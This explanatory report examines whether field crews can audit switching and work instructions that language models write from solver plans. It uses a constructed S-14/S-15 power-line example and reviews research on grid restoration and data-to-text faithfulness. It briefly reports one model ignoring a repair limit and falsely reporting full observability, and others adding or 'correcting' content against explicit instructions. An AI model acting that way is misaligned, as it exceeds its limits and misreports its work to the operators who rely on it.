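# Can field crews audit work instructions written by language models?

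## Plans, instructions and what it means to audit them

Work on power lines, railways and building sites usually starts from a plan made by someone other than the worker. To repair a damaged line, a utility has to decide which switches to open and in what order, whom to send, and which customers can get power by another route in the meantime. Software can do much of this and produce a machine-readable plan, which is a structured list of actions, places, times, people and conditions that software can process. The line worker needs an instruction, which is the text or speech that tells a worker what to do. For a long time people wrote instructions themselves or filled in a fixed form. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them too, and employers have reasons to want this. It is much less clear whether the workers who receive these instructions can check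 them.

### From solver to crew

A solver is software that computes a plan from stated goals and limits, without a language model. The approver, who may be a dispatcher, planner or engineer, releases the instruction, and the field crew carries out the plan on site. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (Arka, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process for a power grid after a disaster. A solver picks which failed measuring units to restore first, a language model explains the choice, and an operator approves or changes it. The calculation represents repair crews as a limit on how many units can be restored at each step. Once the operator approves, the software updates its record of the grid as if the crews had done the work. The tests used simulated grids and involved no field crews.

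The solver, the approver and the crew in such a chain work from very different information. The solver has the network model and whatever else engineers feed into it. If somebody has operated a switch by hand and not reported it, the solver will calculate with the old position. The approver has a wider view that includes other outages and crews, and usually has the plan on a screen. The crew has the narrowest view of the system but can best see the site, including the number plate on the switch, the position of its blades and the actual damage.

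Older practice narrows this gap by making the person who operates the switches think the job through beforehand. Under the *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2024) of the Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal transmission operator, the switchman inspects the equipment before asking the dispatcher to approve a switching order. Whoever writes the order is to walk through the switching, mentally or on foot. A switchman carrying out a colleague's order must first review it, then initial it to show understanding and agreement. A crew that receives finished text from a language model has done none of this unless the employer adds these steps.

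### What templates already did

Computers were already generating some crew instructions by 2006. *Study of Outage Request Switching and Clearance Forms*, published that year by EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, examined 36 sets of switching instructions from 29 utilities. At one utility, a computerised scheduling system filled in a spreadsheet template and sent it to the field. The crew printed the file before leaving for the job, then wrote in the names and the order number when the dispatcher issued the order by radio.

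Oracle's *Planned Switching*, a manual for a current network management product, describes a switching sheet as a table of steps with fields for the operation, the device, the status and the crew instructed. Operators can copy a template or have the software generate the steps that restore the equipment to how it was. The sheet moves through fixed states, including requested, prepared, checked, approved and issued. When a change to the network model affects a device on the sheet, the software flags the step and blocks execution until someone verifies it.

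Templates make instructions much easier to check because the same entry in the plan always produces the same words. Bonneville's rules protect this consistency by requiring each step to start on its own line, allowing only approved abbreviations, and forbidding changes to an order after approval. The drawback is that outsiders can barely read the text. EPRI found abbreviated verbs or symbols on five of the eight forms meant only for field use, and one of its sample lines begins "CL, BK, & T".

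Language models could remove that drawback. *How can LLMs learn to 'read the room'?* (Vazquez, 2026) gives the example of a building site where robots and people share the work. The site manager cares about costs and deadlines, a planning expert wants the probability of success, and the worker needs clear steps. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a prototype built for this purpose. It writes a different explanation of the same plan for each type of reader, and a new one when the plan changes. The 32 participants in the evaluation came from universities and industry: 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and four people from finance or management. They judged tone, detail and format, and whether a revised text helped them understand. They were not asked to find a mistake, and there was no group of field workers.

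Another attraction is being able to produce instructions in different languages. In *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, a paper on factory assembly manuals, D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose making the target language a setting, so that the facts stay in one engineering record and only the wording changes. They also point out that manuals easily fall out of date when engineers revise a design, which is an argument for generating the text again each time. Yet they count a wrong torque value or a missing isolation warning as an engineering defect, however well the sentence reads. Fast rewriting also fits badly with a rule like Bonneville's, because if nobody may alter an approved order, any new wording is a new order that needs its own approval.

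### A constructed example

The following case is fictional and simplified. A power line runs from its normal supply through switch S-14 to a tie switch, S-15, which can connect it to a neighbouring line. S-15 is normally open, so the two lines are normally separate. A storm has damaged the section between the two switches. A solver produces this record:

| Step | Action | Object | Who | Condition |
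|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OPEN | S-14 | crew | none |
| 2 | CONFIRM OPEN | S-15 | crew | step 1 done |
| 3 | TEST VOLTAGE; APPLY GROUNDS | section S-14 to S-15 | crew | step 2 done; ground only if no voltage |
| 4 | REPAIR | section S-14 to S-15 | crew | grounds applied |
| 5 | REMOVE GROUNDS; REPORT CLEAR | section S-14 to S-15 | crew to dispatcher | repair done |
| 6 | CLOSE | S-14 | crew | dispatcher's order only |

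A faithful instruction could read:

1. Open switch S-14.
2. Confirm that tie switch S-15 is open.
3. Test the line between S-14 and S-15 for voltage. If there is no voltage, apply grounds.
4. Repair the line between S-14 and S-15.
5. When the repair is done, remove the grounds and report to the dispatcher that the line is clear.
6. Close S-14 only when the dispatcher orders it.

Opening S-14 cuts off the normal supply. Step 2 is needed because the section has a second possible supply. If S-15 stayed closed, the neighbouring line would feed the section from the far end, and opening S-14 would protect nobody. For this kind of work, OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, requires the employer to ensure that every switch through which a known source could feed the line is open.

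The voltage test detects any supply that the switching missed, such as one missing from the map. Grounds, which are cables that connect the line to earth, protect the crew if somebody energises the line by mistake. OSHA requires them to be arranged so that workers aren't exposed to dangerous differences in voltage and the equipment that cuts off the power isn't delayed. The line is safe to repair only once the grounds are in place.

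The grounds have to come off before S-14 closes, because closing it with them on would short-circuit the supply. The crew reports to the dispatcher that people and grounds are off the line. Step 6 depends on the dispatcher because the crew can see its own members but may not know of a second crew further along. Under the OSHA rule, nobody may start to re-energise the line until every crew working on it has released its clearance, the formal permission to work.

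The example leaves out granting that clearance, which should happen before the voltage test, and placing the warning tags that normally go on the open switches. A real order might leave out the tags too. One utility in the EPRI study left tagging out of its instructions because it trained its switching staff to place tags as part of the trade. The omission was harmless for those staff, but a contractor from another region might not know that a step was missing.

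### Auditability depends on who is checking

The six-step instruction above has fidelity, meaning it contains everything the plan requires and nothing the plan does not support. Anyone can confirm this in a minute or two by comparing the text with the table. A crew given only the text can't check it, because a version with a missing step could look just as complete.

Most writing on AI governance treats auditability as a property of a system. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define it as an AI system's capacity to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. They expect the auditors to be internal audit teams, certification bodies and outside researchers, who have documents, logs and time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists ten principles for managing AI agents,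 with auditability, legibility and human oversight as separate principles.

Field work needs a narrower definition, under which an instruction is auditable for a given person if that person can check it against its source, the rules and the site with the information and time available. Auditability therefore depends on the person and what he or she has, as well as on the instruction. The same six steps become easier to audit if the crew also has the table, or a diagram that shows S-15 as a second supply. The forms that EPRI collected suggest that field staff have often had less to go on than the control room. The purpose of the switching appeared on 21 of the 27 forms that both groups could use, and on four of the eight meant only for the field. Three of the 27 had a drawing or similar material attached, and none of the eight did. These figures describe paperwork from twenty years ago and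 do not show what crews knew from other sources, such as a briefing or a radio call.

Auditability is easy to confuse with transparency, explanation and traceability. Transparency means disclosing information, for example that a language model wrote the text, and which one. A line worker at S-14 can know this and still be unable to tell whether S-14 is the right switch. An explanation gives reasons. "Open S-14 because the damage lies beyond it" is useful to a reader who can see where the damage is, but a model can produce an equally fluent reason for the wrong switch. Traceability means being able to find the source of a statement later. In the design by D'Souza and colleagues, a reviewer can follow a sentence back to the field in the engineering record that authorised it, and Arka and colleagues log every calculation behind a recommendation. Such records help a reviewer at a desk or an investigator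 after an accident, but they help the crew only if the crew can open them before acting.

### Three comparisons

Checking an instruction can mean comparing the instruction with the plan, the plan with the rules, or the instruction with the site. Each comparison requires different information, and passing one is weak evidence of passing the others.

The approver can compare the instruction with the plan by checking each row of the table against the text for the same devices, order and conditions. Software can do part of this check. The check shows only whether the instruction matches the plan, so an instruction that accurately describes a dangerous plan will pass.

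Comparing the plan with the rules is a way to find that danger. Suppose the solver had treated S-15 as open because the network model lists it as normally open, and had left out step 2. The wording could match the plan and the job would still break the rule on second supplies. The comparison requires knowledge of the rules and the network, which a dispatcher should have. An experienced crew knows many of the rules by heart and might notice the missing step from the text alone, provided somebody had told them that S-15 was there.

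Somebody has to be standing at the equipment to compare the instruction with the site. Bonneville's procedure requires this comparison. Immediately before operating a disconnect switch, the switchman compares its number or name with the order and, where possible, checks its position. If a switch is not in the expected position, all further switching stops until the switchman has consulted the dispatcher or substation operator. This would catch an S-15 that somebody had closed during the night, after the solver had finished. The check works only if the text names each device exactly as its label does. A template guarantees that match, but a free rewording may not.

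A person who has the means to compare may still not do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human factors research that separates two kinds of error caused by this bias. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a crew opens the switch named in the text although the damage is plainly on another line. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when nobody looks for a second supply because the text mentions only one.

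## How language models produce crew instructions

Systems can use a language model at several stages of producing crew instructions. In some, the model only puts a finished plan into words. In others, it runs a solver and explains the answer to the approver. In the most ambitious systems, the model chooses the plan, for example by deciding which crew goes to which fault.

The more the model decides, the less an approver learns from comparing the instructions with the plan. When a solver made the plan, the comparison checks the model's instructions against a plan it didn't make, but when the model also made the plan, even a perfect match shows only that it described its own choice correctly.

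Nearly all the evidence on these designs comes from simulations and small demonstrations, and none of the tests involved a field crew. The text is mostly meant for operators and planners in offices.

### Wording a finished plan

The system that D'Souza and colleagues propose for factory assembly manuals leaves very few choices to the language model. Software converts a product's digital design, a CAD model in the standard STEP exchange format, into a "ProductGraph", a record with fixed, typed fields. Each part has a name, a material and a part number. Each link between two parts has one of six types, such as "insert" or "containment", and may include a torque value. All later stages use this record, and the software rejects any output that doesn't fit the record's fields.

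Ordinary code then works out the order of assembly. A link means that one part must be in place before another, as a housing must be in place before anything goes into it. The program repeatedly finds a part whose prerequisites are all in the order already and adds it next. If several parts are ready at once, it picks one but marks them as ambiguous, so that a reviewer knows the links did not force that order. If the links contradict each other, no correct order exists. The program then records the contradiction and still produces a list, but only for diagnosis.

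The system then calls the language model separately for each step. The model receives an excerpt of the record containing the step number, the parts with their quantities and materials, the links between them and any stored safety warnings. The prompt requires it to write one imperative sentence, copy names, quantities and torque exactly, and add no safety advice of its own. Engineers call it grounding when they restrict a model to facts from a named record. For the step that fastens the motor, the excerpt listed four M4 hex bolts and a torque of 2.5 newton-metres, and the finished page included both figures. The excerpt listed no tool, so naming a particular wrench would have broken the rules even if it was the right one.

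The software also stores each sentence with a fingerprint of its slice, so the same slice returns the same sentence on a later run. This restores some of the consistency of a template. D'Souza and colleagues don't treat the rules as a guarantee, because the model can break rules that are only text in a prompt.

Using this design for power lines instead of factories would require care over what goes into a slice. The system withholds links that only fix the order of assembly, because the step numbers already show the order. In the example of switch S-14, the condition "step 1 done" could be left out for the same reason, but "dispatcher's order only" would have to stay in because it concerns permission, which a step number can't express. If the record's designer filed both as ordering conditions, the model would write "Close switch S-14" as the last step, without the dispatcher's condition.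 Because the mistake would be in the record, that instruction would match its slice, yet it could kill somebody further along the line.

After the instructions are written, the software adds quality flags using rules that match words in part names. A bolt without a torque value gets a flag, and an electrical part gets a warning to disconnect the power. In the case study, the rules also put the electrical warning on the motor bracket because its name contains "motor". A second language-model call reviewed each sentence and found nothing more. A human reviewer can then edit sentences, reorder steps, and add or clear flags. The software will not export the manual until the reviewer has resolved the required flags. The reviewer's order replaces the computed one, so reordering can fix sequence errors or introduce them.

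The case study was one run on a six-part assembly that comes with the software: a base plate, a motor bracket, a motor, a set of bolts, a shaft coupler and a cover plate. The program substitutes this assembly when its CAD-reading component is unavailable, so the run began with a ready-made record and didn't test whether the software can extract one from a real design. The assembly had eight links and only one possible order, which the program found. The whole process took about 20 to 35 seconds. The run shows that the stages work together, but one easy case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and no one in the study assembled the product from the manual.

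### Calling a solver and explaining the result

In the disaster-recovery system of Arka and colleagues, the language model both coordinates and describes the work. The failed devices are phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current at points on the grid. A point counts as observable if it or a direct neighbour has a working unit. The solver plans three steps ahead, proposes only the first, and recalculates once that step is complete.

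A fixed set of functions does all the arithmetic, and the language model requests them in turn. One scores the zones of the grid and divides the repair budget among them, another proposes which units to restore, and others apply the approved step and measure the result. A separate program checks each request, runs the function and logs its inputs and outputs.

In one logged step, the grid had four zones, and the model called the planning function with a budget of one restoration each for zones 0, 2 and 3 and none for zone 1. The function returned units 50, 51 and 2. The model then explained to the operator that zones 0 and 2 still needed better observability, that zone 1 needed nothing and that zone 3 was getting one unit to extend its coverage. The operator can check the numbers in this explanation against the log before approving the step.

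Operators can also put questions to the model, but the explanations in its answers seem less reliable. When asked which zone was least observable, the model's answer was zone 2, and the reason it gave was that only one unit was active there. But the system measures observability as the share of points covered, and one well-placed unit can cover more points than two badly placed ones. The answer may well have been right, but an operator who accepted the reason would have learned the wrong rule for judging later cases.

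Arka and colleagues tested the explanations on eight planning steps from two simulated disasters. For each step, a person wrote a reference explanation from the software's figures. The model's version passed if it named the same priority zone or followed the same budget logic, and if it contained no unsupported device numbers or budgets. All eight passed. The researchers present this as a check of faithfulness, not a user study.

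Explanations could pass the test even when their reasons differed from those in the human reference. In one step, the reference explanation was that zone 0 had the lowest priority score, so the other three zones shared the budget. The model's explanation was that the budget went to the least observable zones. These reasons differ because priority combines a zone's importance with its lack of observability, but the pair counted as consistent. In the next step, the reference put more emphasis on zone 2 than on zone 0, while the model's explanation was only that both needed improvement, and this pair also passed. Fidelity requires that the model invent no devices and that its explanations be complete. The test is reasonable evidence of the first in these eight cases, but much weaker evidence of the second.

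Using a language model to coordinate the functions also affected the results. Arka and colleagues ran the same functions without one for comparison. On the larger of their two test grids, the results did not differ when 70% of the sensors had failed. When 90% had failed, the version with the model needed 7.76% more steps on average, and about 22% of runs ended before the whole grid was observable. Most of these runs had many zones and a small budget. In some, the budget was too small, and in others the model stopped because progress had stalled or because it had reached its limit on output length.

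Removing the solver was far worse. Given the whole task in one prompt, the model ignored the limit on repairs, switched on every failed sensor at once and reported full observability. The model was GPT-4o mini, which was small and old by 2026, so a current one might coordinate better. Even with a newer model, there is still good reason to leave the calculation to a solver, because a logged calculation is much easier to verify than an answer with no calculation behind it.

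All this text is for the operator. The system assumes the repair will succeed once the operator approves it, so no stage writes instructions for the crew sent to unit 50, and no test includes a blocked road or a unit beyond repair.

Tailoring text to different readers is more developed in supply-chain planning. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a system in which a solver decides what stock a retailer should move between distribution centres, and when. Language models then summarise the result for the intended readers, who all work in offices: an analyst sees individual items, a manager sees product families and an executive sees regions. One model adapts a standing template to the reader's role and request, and a second checks whether the summary is complete. In a demonstration with a simulated shortage at one of five centres, the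 generated report described the transfer of 294 units and savings of $394,734.

Such summaries depend on leaving things out, which is harmless when an executive doesn't need a list of items. Crew instructions are a harder case, because a step such as tagging may be safe to leave out for one crew but not for another. The retail system's template also restricts reported savings to cases where the projected cost without a transfer exceeds the cost with it, so a transfer that lost money would not appear among the savings.

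Users of the retail system can also ask in ordinary language for changes to its settings, such as supply limits or demand forecasts, and a language model makes the changes. The solver still does the calculation, but the model now influences what the solver calculates. If the model misinterprets a request, the solver will find a very good answer to the wrong problem, and the summary may describe that answer accurately.

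### Choosing the plan

The main argument for letting a language model choose is that solvers can take too long on large problems. *LARA* (Warrier, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a storm that causes several faults for a utility with two repair crews and one or two mobile generators. The simulation moves in five-minute steps, and a plan that arrives an hour later is of little use.

In LARA, the language model can only choose from options that software has listed. The software first sets the switches by repeatedly closing whichever one restores the most priority-weighted demand without creating a loop in the network. It then lists the options for every crew and fault, with travel times, repair times and estimated benefits, and makes a similar list for the generators. The model receives these lists with a description of the network and returns assignments, such as crew 1 to fault 2, with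 its reasoning. The software checks that each assignment is on the list. The system normally requests three plans at once, simulates each for a short period and carries out the one with the best score. The process repeats when a crew or generator becomes idle.

The score is the amount of power restored over time, weighted by customer priority, as a percentage of what a solver achieved. In 50 simulated scenarios on a 13-node network, LARA scored 95.58%, while a simple method that sent each crew to the nearest fault scored 58.20%. In ten scenarios on a 33-node network, LARA scored 112.99%.

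Warrier and colleagues stopped the solver after an hour, when it had found the best possible plan in only one of the ten scenarios. A score above 100% is therefore best read as the model producing, in 18 seconds, a fairly good plan that was better than the solver's, not one that beat the best possible plan. On the smaller network, the solver always finished and the model had no advantage. Both took about five seconds, but LARA needed an average of 8.27 steps to restore every customer, compared with 4.44 for the solver.

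Part of the result on the larger network also comes from the simulator. With one proposal instead of three, the score was 103.83%. The model's reasoning gives the case for proposing the plan, but the plan was chosen because it had the highest simulated score. An approver would also need to see the scores of the rejected plans.

In LARA, "feasible" means only that an option respects travel times, the generators' limits and the ban on loops. Warrier and colleagues left voltage limits and line capacity for future work, and their model of the job doesn't include testing for voltage or applying grounds. The output "crew 1 to fault 2" stops roughly where the S-14 table begins, so a person or another system still has to write the steps that keep the crew safe.

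Average scores can also hide rare and severe failures. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, looked for these with a test set of 800 simulated outages. A language model had to restore power after the damaged section had been cut off, using reports that were complete in one version of each outage and sparse, noisy, outdated or conflicting in the others. They measured its performance as regret:

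regret = (cost of the model's actions − cost of the best plan found) ÷ (cost of doing nothing − cost of the best plan found)

The shortfall is the electricity that customers went without over four hours, with more weight on commercial and industrial customers. Suppose the shortfall is 1,000 if nothing is done and 200 under the best plan. A model whose actions lead to a shortfall of 280 has a regret of (280 − 200) ÷ (1,000 − 200), or 0.1. A regret of zero means that the model matched the best plan, and one means that it did the same as or worse than doing nothing.

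The median regret was zero for all five models, so each matched the best known plan in at least half of its runs. The 95th percentile ranged from 0.814 to 1.000, so in the worst 5% of runs, even the best model's plans lost more than four-fifths of the possible benefit, and plans from two of the models achieved none of it. An approver who has seen many excellent plans has little reason to expect the next one to be useless, and its accompanying text may be just as fluent.

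All five language models were small open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to how the strongest systems of late 2026 would perform. When reports were noisy, two simpler methods did better than all five. Mean regret was 0.054 for an idealised version of conventional restoration software, 0.060 for a rule that always took the most valuable next action, and 0.089 for the best language model.

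Small changes to the prompt had large and inconsistent effects. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary removed the explanation of the procedure and kept only the required output format, the smallest model's mean regret rose by 0.668 and another model's fell by 0.049. A utility that edits its prompt should probably retest the system as if it were new.

In FLARE, a separate program tested each action first and blocked any that would overload a line or energise a fault, so no unsafe action took effect. That program had access to the true state of the simulated network. A check on a real network would have to rely on the control room's network model. If someone changed a switch without reporting it, the model would be wrong, and the check could approve a plan that FLARE's program would block.

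Newer work uses stronger models and more elaborate checks. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) divides the task among five agents, most of them separate calls to GPT-5.4. One agent writes four to six plans from a list of feasible actions. Software simulates each plan with a full calculation of voltages and line loads, and another agent uses the results to pick one. The system carries out only the first action and then plans again. On 25 simulated outages for each of three networks, it restored more priority-weighted demand than a search method without a language model. On the smallest network, with ten actions allowed, the system scored 2.82 and the search method 2.73, while on the largest they scored 3.23 and 2.47.

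Their system also explains why it rejected the alternatives, which LARA's reasoning may not do. In the published example, it recommended supplying the customers at point 5 because this restored a critical load, broke no limit and led to a strong overall result. An operator could check each of these reasons against the simulation's output. However, one agent chooses the plan and another explains the choice afterwards, so the explanation can describe the plan's merits correctly without revealing why it was chosen. Chowdhury and Li report that the agents always returned correctly formatted output on the largest network, but they did not test whether operators could use the explanations to spot a poor plan.

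Developers can also train a model on a solver's decisions. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) does this for the deliberate power cuts that utilities use to prevent wildfires. The model learns to imitate a solver's choice of which additional lines to disconnect, and it answers in a fixed grammar that other software can read and verify. The solver runs in advance, for training, so when the model is in use an approver has no solver's answer to compare with the model's unless someone runs the solver again.

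Work on Chinese grids comes closest to producing the actual steps of a switching job. Crews and operators there work from operation tickets, which are written lists of switching steps. *Large Model-Driven Task Generation and Multidimensional Verification for Power Grid Operation* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on past tickets and grid data. Most of the team works for the Dongguan city power supply bureau. A rule engine first screens the incoming measurements. The model then proposes a sequence of operations, and the rule engine checks it for electrical safety, compatible equipment, sound network connections and compliance with operating rules. If the sequence fails, the software reports the broken rule to the model, which tries again.

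This loop can remove any error that somebody has written a rule for, but no others, and old tickets may teach the model habits that make sense only locally, such as leaving out tagging. The evidence is also thin. The main results are an accuracy of 94.35% in recognising features of grid data and a response time of 8.2 milliseconds. Neither figure measures the share of tickets that were correct, and the researchers did not test the tickets on crews. Despite its title, the paper describes a small custom network with six encoder layers, not a general-purpose language model.

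The crew has a place in most of the restoration simulations, but a very reduced one:

| System | What represents the crew |
|---|---|
| Arka and colleagues | A limit on the number of sensors restored per step |
| Warrier and colleagues | A position, a travel speed and a repair rate |
| Subrahmanyam and Choudhary | Travel time to hand-operated switches, and a 45-minute inspection that may return a wrong result |
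| Chowdhury and Li | Nothing; repairing a line is a single action, like closing a switch |

None of these simulated crews reads instructions, asks questions or refuses jobs, so the simulations can show whether a plan is good but not whether a crew would notice a bad one.

### What utilities have put in the field

Few published accounts cover language models in utilities' field work, and they come mainly from software vendors and the trade press. The ones discussed here describe tools that answer questions, summarise documents or analyse images, but none describes a model that writes the steps of a job for a crew. Such systems may well be in use somewhere, since utilities have little reason to publicise internal tools.

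SA Power Networks, South Australia's electricity distributor, has gone furthest in giving field workers generated text. SAP's *SA Power Networks* (2025), a customer story from the company's software supplier, describes an app for technicians' mobile devices. Technicians ask questions in ordinary language, and the app answers from manuals the company has uploaded. It can also show site conditions, access problems and safety concerns. The utility's head of digital technology said that the line-inspection manual alone has 600 pages and that searching it on a small screen in a remote area takes far too long.

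The technician can open the exact passage behind an answer while on site. The other systems give this access only to people at desks. It is a limited check, because a passage from the manual for a different type of transformer would support the answer just as well. The technician would have to notice that the manual was for different equipment.

SAP gives no figures for how often the answers are right or how often technicians open the source. The 99% success rate SAP claims is for a separate statistical model that predicts which poles are unlikely to corrode. The app is a reference tool, however good its answers are, because the technician decides what to ask and the job still comes from the utility's normal planning process.

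iTnews' *NBN Co using AI to draft incident reports, prepare field crews* (2026) mentions no AI-written instructions, although its headline could suggest them. NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, uses AI to draft reports on internal IT failures. For field crews, it uses image analysis to make repairs to damaged infrastructure more efficient.

According to iTnews' *SA Power taps AI to reduce field job "knockbacks"*, SA Power Networks is also testing whether AI can use the history of earlier jobs to predict when staff will arrive at a site and find that the work can't go ahead. These jobs now return to the office, where planners find out what went wrong and plan them again. The article doesn't give the number of knockbacks or break down their causes, but some presumably happen because the plan didn't fit the site. If so, the company already has records of crews catching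 mistakes made by human planners and conventional software.

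## Errors introduced when a plan is put into words

A job can fail on site even when the plan is right, because the written instruction departs from it. A language model can introduce such an error every time it writes. The job at switches S-14 and S-15 can illustrate seven classes of these errors.

### Seven ways to depart from a plan

| Error | What the plan requires | Faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|
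| Wrong identifier or number | Open S-14 | "Open switch S-41." |
| Missing step | Confirm that S-15 is open | No check of S-15 |
| Changed order | Test for voltage, then apply grounds | "Apply grounds, then test the line for voltage." |
| Lost condition | Close S-14 on the dispatcher's order only | "Report that the line is clear and close S-14." |
| Unsupported addition | Confirm that S-15 is open | "Confirm that S-15 is open. A look from the road is enough." |
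| Vague reference | Close S-14 on the dispatcher's order only | "Close the switch when the dispatcher orders it." |
| Outdated version | A revised plan that also opens a switch S-16 | The six steps of the original plan |

If an instruction has S-41 in place of S-14, and there is a switch S-41 elsewhere on the network, opening it cuts off customers who should have kept their power. S-14 is still closed, so the damaged section stays live, and workers may not find out until the voltage test in step 3. A wrong quantity is the same kind of error, but there may be no later test to catch it. If a small bolt needs a torque of 2.5 newton-metres and the instruction has 25, the worker will probably break the bolt.

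Leaving out the check of S-15 is usually harmless because the switch is normally open. If it is closed, the crew again has to rely on the voltage test to detect the problem. If somebody closes S-15 after the test, only the grounds protect the crew.

If the instructions put grounding before the voltage test, a step meant to protect the worker becomes dangerous. Attaching a ground to a live line short-circuits it and can cause an electric arc right in front of the worker. Testing afterward is too late to prevent this, and a line that is already grounded will read as dead in any case.

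Omitting the words "on the dispatcher's order" is just as serious, because no later step protects a second crew on the line. The faulty sentence still mentions a report to the dispatcher, so it looks much like the correct one.

An addition that the plan doesn't support can be reasonable advice in general but wrong for the job. A typical three-phase switch has one blade for each phase, and one blade can stick closed when the others open, which is hard to see from the road.

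This job has two switches, so a vague reference to a switch leaves the crew to choose between them. If they closed S-15, the neighbouring line would supply the repaired section, and it may not have the capacity.

An instruction can become outdated if the plan changes after the model writes it. Suppose a farm's generator can feed the section through switch S-16, and an engineer adds this switch to the plan after the instruction is written. The instruction still matches the old plan, but a crew that follows it leaves the generator connected. If the generator is idle during the voltage test and starts an hour later, only the grounds protect the crew.

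### Faithful wording of a wrong plan

The check of S-15 could also be missing from an instruction because the solver left it out of the plan. The crew would read the same words in both cases. Models that draft plans themselves often leave out steps. In *VerifyLLM* (2025), a study of robot task plans, they omitted an average of 10 to 11 necessary actions per plan.

*Is Vibe Coding the Future* (Uddin, 2026) gives construction safety examples of vibe coding, which means asking a language model for a program in ordinary language and using it without studying the code. In one example, the model was asked, in the voice of a foreman, for a tool to check whether scaffold planks would hold two people. The program compared a combined weight of 360 pounds with an assumed plank strength of 500 pounds and reported that the planks were safe. OSHA requires a scaffold to support at least four times the intended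 load, which here is 1,440 pounds. The output accurately described the program's calculation, but the calculation was wrong because it left out this safety margin.

Of the 384 programs that ran without crashing, 174 (45.3%) applied the safety rules incorrectly. These are errors in the reasoning behind the text, so they should not count toward an estimate of how often a model misstates a plan that someone gives it.

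### Error rates in text generated from data

Nobody appears to have published error rates for crew instructions that a language model wrote from a finished plan. The closest measurements come from data-to-text generation, in which a model turns structured records into sentences. These tests involved researchers and annotators, not field workers.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models sets of one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Each model had to put a set into one or a few sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Some facts were true, and the researchers had altered or invented others. Another language model, Kimi K3, compared each text with its facts and labelled the errors. The figures below show the share of texts with each kind of error,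 given as ranges because the researchers reported separate rates for facts that the model took to be true, fictional or false.

| Error in the text | Two largest models | Three smallest models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported information | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| Missing fact | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Wrong person, place or thing | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |
| Wrong relation between the right things | 0.7–1.3% | 4.1–6.1% |
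| Relation reversed | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |

The largest models were Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, both of which anyone can download. The smallest had roughly two to three billion parameters. A utility that wanted to run a model offline on a cheap device in a truck might need one that small.

These rates depend heavily on which model judges the texts. A second automated judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, found unsupported information in 3.2% to 10.7% of the large models' texts, at least five times as many as Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3's faithfulness scores exactly matched the researchers' ratings on 71.3% of a held-out sample, compared with 48.1% for DeepSeek, so the lower rates are probably more accurate. Kochelka and colleagues nevertheless treat the difference as a sign of how sensitive the labels are to the choice of judge.

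One of the nine models, Llama 4 Scout, sometimes corrected its input. When the record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, the model wrote 1620, the correct year, although the prompt required it to keep every value. This was rare, and altered facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. A stronger instruction to treat the record as authoritative made almost no difference. This matters for field work because a plan can be unusual for a good reason. After a storm, the right plan may be to close a tie switch that nearly every earlier order kept open. If a model "corrects" that step, the crew's instructions no longer match the plan.

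The test is also relevant to giving each crew instructions in its own language. The two large models' average faithfulness score was 4.97 in English and only slightly lower, 4.85, in Upper Sorbian, which has very few speakers. The small models' average fell from 4.70 to 1.43, partly because they answered in the wrong language or copied the record unchanged.

The facts in this test had no sequence or conditions, so the rates cover wrong identifiers, omissions and additions, but not changes in sequence, lost conditions or outdated versions. In the S-14 job, the errors with the fewest later safeguards were grounding before testing and closing without the dispatcher's order, and there is no comparable rate for either.

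Models make more errors when they put longer and messier records into words. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) tested models on five kinds of record and used GPT-5.1 to count the errors in each text. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.12 errors in a short description of a person or thing, 0.37 in an ice hockey summary, 0.53 in a chart caption, 0.76 in a weather forecast and 1.05 in a description of a mobile phone. The records for the forecasts were more than twenty times as long as those for the short descriptions. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, averaged 6.10 errors per forecast.

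Training on the right kind of record made a large difference. Song and colleagues had a large model write texts from the five kinds of record, then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on those texts. The trained model made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on four of the five kinds, including 0.03 per hockey summary, but it still made 4.47 per forecast. A utility with one fixed plan format might get good results from a small model trained on that format, though it would have to test the long jobs separately.

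Human annotators who checked part of the results agreed closely on which statements were incorrect, but much less on which were misleading. Vague references are likely to cause similar disagreement, because "the switch" is clear to a reader who knows of only one switch.

Models seem especially prone to adding content. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), four models reworded contributions to public consultations. Added analysis or conclusions made up 72% of all errors, even though the prompt told the models not to add anything. Missing or misunderstood content made up 12%. These are shares of the errors, not of the texts, and an opinion leaves more room for comment than a row in a switching plan. But D'Souza and colleagues rely on a similar instruction to keep safety advice out of their assembly steps.

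Many evaluations measure how closely a generated text resembles a reference text instead of counting its errors. This would be a poor test for crew instructions, because an instruction with "S-41" in place of "S-14" is almost identical to the correct one. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) concludes that similarity scores are not enough to judge faithfulness, and that models differ in both the number and kinds of errors they make. Its manual check looked for false statements but not systematically for omissions, so an instruction that skipped S-15 could pass such a check.

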